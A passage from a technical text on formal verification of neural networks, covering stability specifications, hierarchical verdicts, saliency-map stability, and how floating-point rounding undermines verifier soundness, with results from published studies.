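Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues tested a property of this kind at Airbus in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024). Their networks replace a slow simulation of the stress that flight loads cause in aircraft parts. Each network has 216 inputs for the loads, two hidden layers of 165 neurons, and 81 outputs for the stresses. The aim is to schedule maintenance based on the stress each aircraft has undergone, instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet.

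Every input may vary by up to 5% of its own value. The permitted change in each output depends on the original prediction:

- If the prediction is between −10 and 10, it may change by at most 1.
- Otherwise it may change by at most 5% of its size.

Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie", after its shape on a graph. An input point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits. The limit drops at the threshold. An output of 10 may change by 1, but an output of 12 may change by only 0.6, and the limit doesn't return to 1 until the output reaches 20. This may partly explain why nearly all the violations they found were for outputs above 10 in magnitude.

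Verification starts with an attack to push each output beyond its upper and lower limits. CROWN, a method equivalent to DeepPoly, then computes bounds for the points where the attack failed, and an exact mixed-integer solver decides any that remain unresolved. The table shows the results on 1,000 points for two networks, one trained for 2 passes through the data and the other for 500.

| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
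|---|---|---|
| Unstable, found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stable, proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Stable, proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 17 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

All 1,000 points got a definite answer for both networks, and the exact solver found no counterexample that the attack had missed. Most of the time saved came from giving the solver so few points. For the longer-trained network, the solver still spent 307 of the 320 seconds on those 23 points. Longer training did not make the network more stable, and it made CROWN's bounds less effective.

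About 44% of the points failed the test, but their predictions aren't necessarily bad. Suppose a stress is the sum of two effects, 100 from one load and −80 from another, which gives 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9, but the bow tie allows a change of only 1. A network that reproduced this stress perfectly would therefore fail. The same can happen wherever loads partly cancel and the limit is 5% for both inputs and outputs. Ducoffe and colleagues see a need to investigate looser limits, and they describe the networks as early research prototypes.

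In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) applied the definitions of Casadio and colleagues to a numerical output. Their network, with six inputs and only 11 hidden neurons, steers a simulated drone by shifting the drone's centre of mass. The drone is a few centimetres across and modelled on a winged seed. They trained one version of the network for Lipschitz robustness, but checked standard robustness with a permitted change of L/ε because Marabou could not include the distance between the two inputs in the formula.

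This test is much weaker than Lipschitz robustness, which would allow a change of at most Lε. For ε = 0.001 and L = 0.00001, this test permits a change of 0.01, while Lipschitz robustness would permit only 0.00000001. The ordinary network passed this test at 17.0% of the training points and the specially trained one at 23.9%. With ten times the tolerance, the figures were 98.5% and 99.7%. The special training seems to have helped slightly. Several checks with larger balls timed out, even on this tiny network.

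### Verdicts between stable and unstable

For a classifier, the counterpart of a tolerance is a group of classes that are acceptable substitutes for one another. A car that mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign will slow down unnecessarily, which is better than mistaking it for a speed limit sign. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) adds the verdict "abstract safe" for a network whose predictions in the ball all stay within a group that the analyst approved in advance.

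Stability within a group of classes is a trace property, like fixed-class stability, except that each run may end in any class from the group. It can be easier to prove than fixed-class stability. In one example, an analysis puts the score of "stop" between 1 and 3 and the score of "yield" between 2 and 4, with both above the scores of all other signs. Because the ranges overlap, the analysis can't prove that either class always has the highest score. But it does prove that one of the two always will, so the prediction stays in the group of safety-critical signs.

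Marzari and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 100 seconds per image. They compared the usual requirement with requirements based on two groupings of the classes. The finer grouping separates mammals from other animals and land vehicles from other vehicles, while the coarser one only separates animals from vehicles.

| ε | Groups | Stable | Stable within a group | Unsafe | Out of time |
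|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | none | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | finer | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | coarser | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | none | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | finer | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | coarser | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

At 2/255, verification with the coarser groups reaches a result for 8 of the 12 images on which it had timed out. The worst-case difficulty of the problem remains the same.

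The same idea can rank perturbations. In another test, Marzari and colleagues verified a simulated robot that should back away from an approaching person. They perturbed its camera image with a patch of light, with small changes to every pixel, and with randomly blacked-out pixels. All three pushed the robot's movement outside the preferred limits, so an ordinary verifier would have labeled them all unsafe. Under looser limits, the patch of light and the small changes counted as abstract safe, and only the blacked-out pixels remained unsafe.

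The usefulness of the extra verdict depends on how the classes are grouped. Marzari and colleagues put horses among both the mammals and the land vehicles, so confusing a horse with a car counts as acceptable. The chain argument can also fail when groups overlap like this. A network could satisfy the group requirement at every input and still use several classes if a wide enough region of "horse" always separated the cats from the cars, with "horse" playing much the same role as ⊥.

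### When the explanation changes

A prediction can stay the same while the network's apparent reasons for it change. People often look for those reasons in a saliency map, which weights each pixel by its influence on the result. The weight is often the gradient, the rate at which a score or margin changes as the pixel changes. Munakata and colleagues (2023) treat the stability of these maps as a separate property to verify.

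The extended network from Urban's lecture shows the difference. It predicts class 0 on the whole unit square. If s = x0 + x1, its margin is

2 + 1.5s − 3·max(0, s − 1).

The margin rises by 1.5 per unit increase in either input where s is below 1, and falls by 1.5 where s is above 1. The weight of both inputs therefore changes sign at s = 1, so a brighter input counts in favour of class 0 below that point and against class 0 above it, although the prediction never changes.

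Suppose the inputs are two pixels with the values 0.5 and 0.75, and a brightness change darkens both by β. Then s = 1.25 − 2β. The explanation reverses at β = 0.125, but the prediction holds until both pixels are black.

Whether the map counts as changed depends on how one computes it. Many saliency maps show only the size of each weight, which here is 1.5 on both sides, so they would not show the reversal. A map based on the score of class 0 alone, without subtracting the rival class's score, would show a change from 1.5 to 0.5.

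Stable explanations don't imply stable predictions either. A classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels has the same saliency map for every image, but its prediction still changes at the decision boundary.

As with numerical outputs, the requirement needs a tolerance. If the gradient had to be identical within ε of every input, then by the chain argument it would be the same throughout the domain, and the margin would be linear. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant as long as no neuron switches on or off, so a verifier can go from one combination of neuron states to the next and check that each map is close enough to the original. For a single brightness parameter, the combinations occupy a sequence of intervals. The example has two, which meet at β = 0.125.

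## The mathematical network and the program that runs

All the proofs so far concern ⟦M⟧, the behaviours of a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Applying these proofs to the deployed program therefore assumes that rounding never changes a prediction inside P(x).

### Rounding and the order of addition

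Neural networks usually store numbers in the float32 format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. If the exact result of an addition or multiplication is r, the computer normally returns r(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most 2^−24, about 0.00000006.

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so a computer that works out 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000 and returns 0. One that cancels the two large numbers first returns the correct answer, 1. If this sum is the score of class A, and class B always scores 0.5, the two computers predict different classes from the same weights and the same input.

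Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. If rounding changes each score by at most e, it can change the prediction only where the real-valued margin is within 2e of zero. At (1, 0), the seven-line network has a margin of 0.0126, far larger than any float32 error in such a short calculation. But a stability proof has to cover the whole ball, and a ball whose radius is just below the stability radius contains inputs with almost no margin.

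A verifier usually can't know the order of operations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers use for networks, does not record this order. Parallel hardware can produce different results from one run to the next. Some software chooses between several algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload, and some merges layers to save time.

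Rounding can also invalidate a rule that is correct for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x rises for real x. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 higher gives 0.93749994. An interval analysis that takes the output at the upper end as the maximum would slightly underestimate the maximum on an interval from 15 to the higher input.

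### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers run on computers too, so their own calculations also involve rounding. "The bounds are sound" can therefore mean three things:

- **The verifier's arithmetic is sound.** Rounding inside the verifier never makes a bound tighter than exact calculation would.
- **The bounds contain the real-valued output.** For every input in P(x), the exact scores of the mathematical network lie within them.
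- **The bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce**, in whatever order and precision it computes.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier *theoretically sound* if it correctly bounds the real-valued output even though it computes with rounded numbers itself, and *practically sound* if it bounds the outputs of the deployed program, which may vary from run to run.

The sum of three terms shows that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. If a verifier cancels the two large numbers first, it obtains the interval from 1 to 1 without rounding, and this interval contains the real value. The verifier then reports that class A, whose score is the sum, always beats class B, whose score is 0.5. But a program that adds from left to right gets 0 for the sum and predicts B.

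Many leading tools don't guarantee even theoretical soundness. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN and Marabou assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, while PyRAT uses interval arithmetic that accounts for its own rounding. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* also describes a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and the soundness of their implementations.

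### Proofs that failed on real programs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and ran each with five PyTorch implementations of its convolutional layers. For each network, they randomly chose 32 test images that MIPVerify had declared stable, at L∞ radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They altered each image until MIPVerify could only just declare it stable, then searched within the radius of the altered image for another image that the program put in a different class. The table shows how many of these searches succeeded.

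| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, MIPVerify was wrong in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which fits its higher counts. The altered images were borderline by design, so the total isn't a failure rate for ordinary images.

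Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It proved stability for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the borderline ones, so its loose bounds kept it from producing the same false proofs. When they also designed the network, they found false proofs from CROWN too.

In 2025, Szász and colleagues extended this kind of test to several well-known verifiers. They used networks built so that their behaviour depends on features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results, so none was practically sound.

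Lipschitz-based proofs might still have been loose enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a verifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness for networks that compute with real numbers. False proofs existed for all three image classifiers he tried, but in float32 only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, he searched for 8-bit images that would refute the proofs for ordinary test images and found none.

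Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as stable at a radius of 0.3. This time the search found counterexamples to 24 of those proofs. For similarly altered Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it found counterexamples to 204 and 370 proofs, or 2.5% and 7.9%. The true numbers could be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

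How much rounding matters therefore depends largely on where the network comes from. For a float32 network that its owner trained normally, rounding seems to be a minor problem except very close to the stability radius. It is a serious problem when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, because a verifier that ignores rounding can't distinguish an altered network from an ordinary one.

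### The soundness theorem for the deployed program

The earlier theorem showed that M is stable if an over-approximation of its behaviours lies inside A_c. To get a result about the deployed program, we have to replace the behaviours of M. Let M̂ be the program, together with a list of the hardware and software it may run on. Let ⟦M̂⟧_P be the set of all runs it can produce there from inputs in P(x) that its number format can represent. Then:

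If ⟦M̂⟧_P ⊆ T and T ⊆ A_c, then M̂ predicts c for every representable input in P(x).

The proof is the same as before, except that an input may now have several runs, because the order of addition can vary. T must contain all of them. If x is representable, every run from x also ends in c, so the program is own-class stable.

The program must also produce a proper prediction on every run. In floating-point arithmetic, a number that is too large becomes "infinity", and subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number". Murray's method therefore checks, layer by layer, that no value can grow too large for any input in the ball.

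A counterexample for the mathematical network isn't necessarily one for the program either. Cordeiro and colleagues note that some counterexamples that real-valued verifiers found on competition benchmarks may not exist in the floating-point program. Running the program on the input shows whether the counterexample is real.

### Widening the bounds

A verifier can keep its own arithmetic sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. DeepZ and DeepPoly also allow for rounding in the network's operations. Jia and Rinard warn that these allowances depend on how the program computes its sums, and that the Winograd method or lower-precision hardware can invalidate them. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

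Another option is a bound that holds for every order of addition. If u is the largest relative rounding error of one operation, the error in a weighted sum of n terms is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) · Σ_k |w_k · z_k|,

apart from a minute allowance for numbers very close to zero. For the sum of three terms above, this comes to about 36. The resulting interval, from about −35 to 37, contains both 0 and 1, but it is too wide to prove anything about the class.

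For a sum over 784 pixels, the factor in front is about 0.00005 in float32. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, it is 0.47, so the bound allows an error of almost half the total size of the terms. *TAO* (2025) computes similar error bounds for much larger models, including the language model BERT-large, to check results computed on other people's machines. Each of those bounds covers a single operation in one run, whereas a stability proof needs bounds for the whole network and every input in the ball.

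Murray turns such bounds into a required safety margin. Rounding makes Lipschitz-based proofs awkward, because it can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the constant K of the real-valued margin and adds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the real-valued margin and m̂ the program's margin. Let E₀ bound the difference between them at x, and E₁ the difference anywhere in the ball. For every x′ in the ball,

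m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Kε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Kε − E₁.

The program is therefore stable if m̂(x) is greater than Kε + E₀ + E₁. Without rounding, it would be enough for m(x) to be greater than Kε. The table shows the share of test inputs Murray could prove stable with and without allowing for float32 rounding. For the last column, he also ran each network in float64, a more precise format, and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

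| Data | L2 radius | Real arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are much larger relative to the radius than those for handwritten characters, and the bounds on rounding errors grow with the size of the values. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, since a network of the same design lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters.

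Allowing for rounding weakened the results more for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards. Its float32 analysis proved 90.46% of MNIST images both stable and correctly classified, but at most 0.02% of images in each of four other datasets. In real arithmetic, the same method proved between 41% and 75% on those four.

A fixed safety margin is not enough to account for floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard reject the option of proving stability for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the errors can be much larger in some networks. Murray later confirmed this with altered networks. He computes error bounds from the weights, and these bounds grow with the errors. His method proved nothing for the altered networks at the usual radii, and it also proved nothing in float16. It doesn't yet cover merged operations or hardware-specific routines.

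### Exact integer arithmetic

Quantised networks store weights and neuron values as small integers, usually 8 bits long. Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of addition no longer affects the result.

Jia and Rinard explain how a floating-point program can achieve the same effect. If all neuron values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ gives the exact result.

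Quantising a network can change its predictions, so the proof has to be about the quantised version. Suppose the seven-line network rounds every product to two decimal places. At (0.99, 0), the scores become 0.67 for class 0 and 0.66 for class 1, so it predicts class 0, although the real-valued network predicts class 1. If the inputs are also multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1, the L∞ ball of radius 0.01 around (1, 0) contains only four inputs. The rounded network predicts class 0 for all four, so it is stable there, but the real-valued network is not. In other cases, rounding could make a stable network unstable.

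Networks with realistic numbers of inputs have too many cases to check one by one, and verifiers for real-valued networks don't model integer rounding. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, instead translates the exact integer calculation into a mixed-integer program. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied training and verification much less for quantised networks than for real-valued ones.

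### Fixing the deployment environment

Developers can also specify the order of operations, the libraries and the hardware, and then verify the program itself. Specifying them makes ⟦M̂⟧_P smaller but may rule out faster algorithms, and changing any of them can invalidate the proof.

Aviation already has a similar rule. Urban and Miné explain that under its software standard, verifying source code doesn't count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. For conventional C programs, developers can use CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source.

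For neural networks, verifying the source code is the main obstacle. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and worked out the right answers in advance. They then tested eight general-purpose software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. Most could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.
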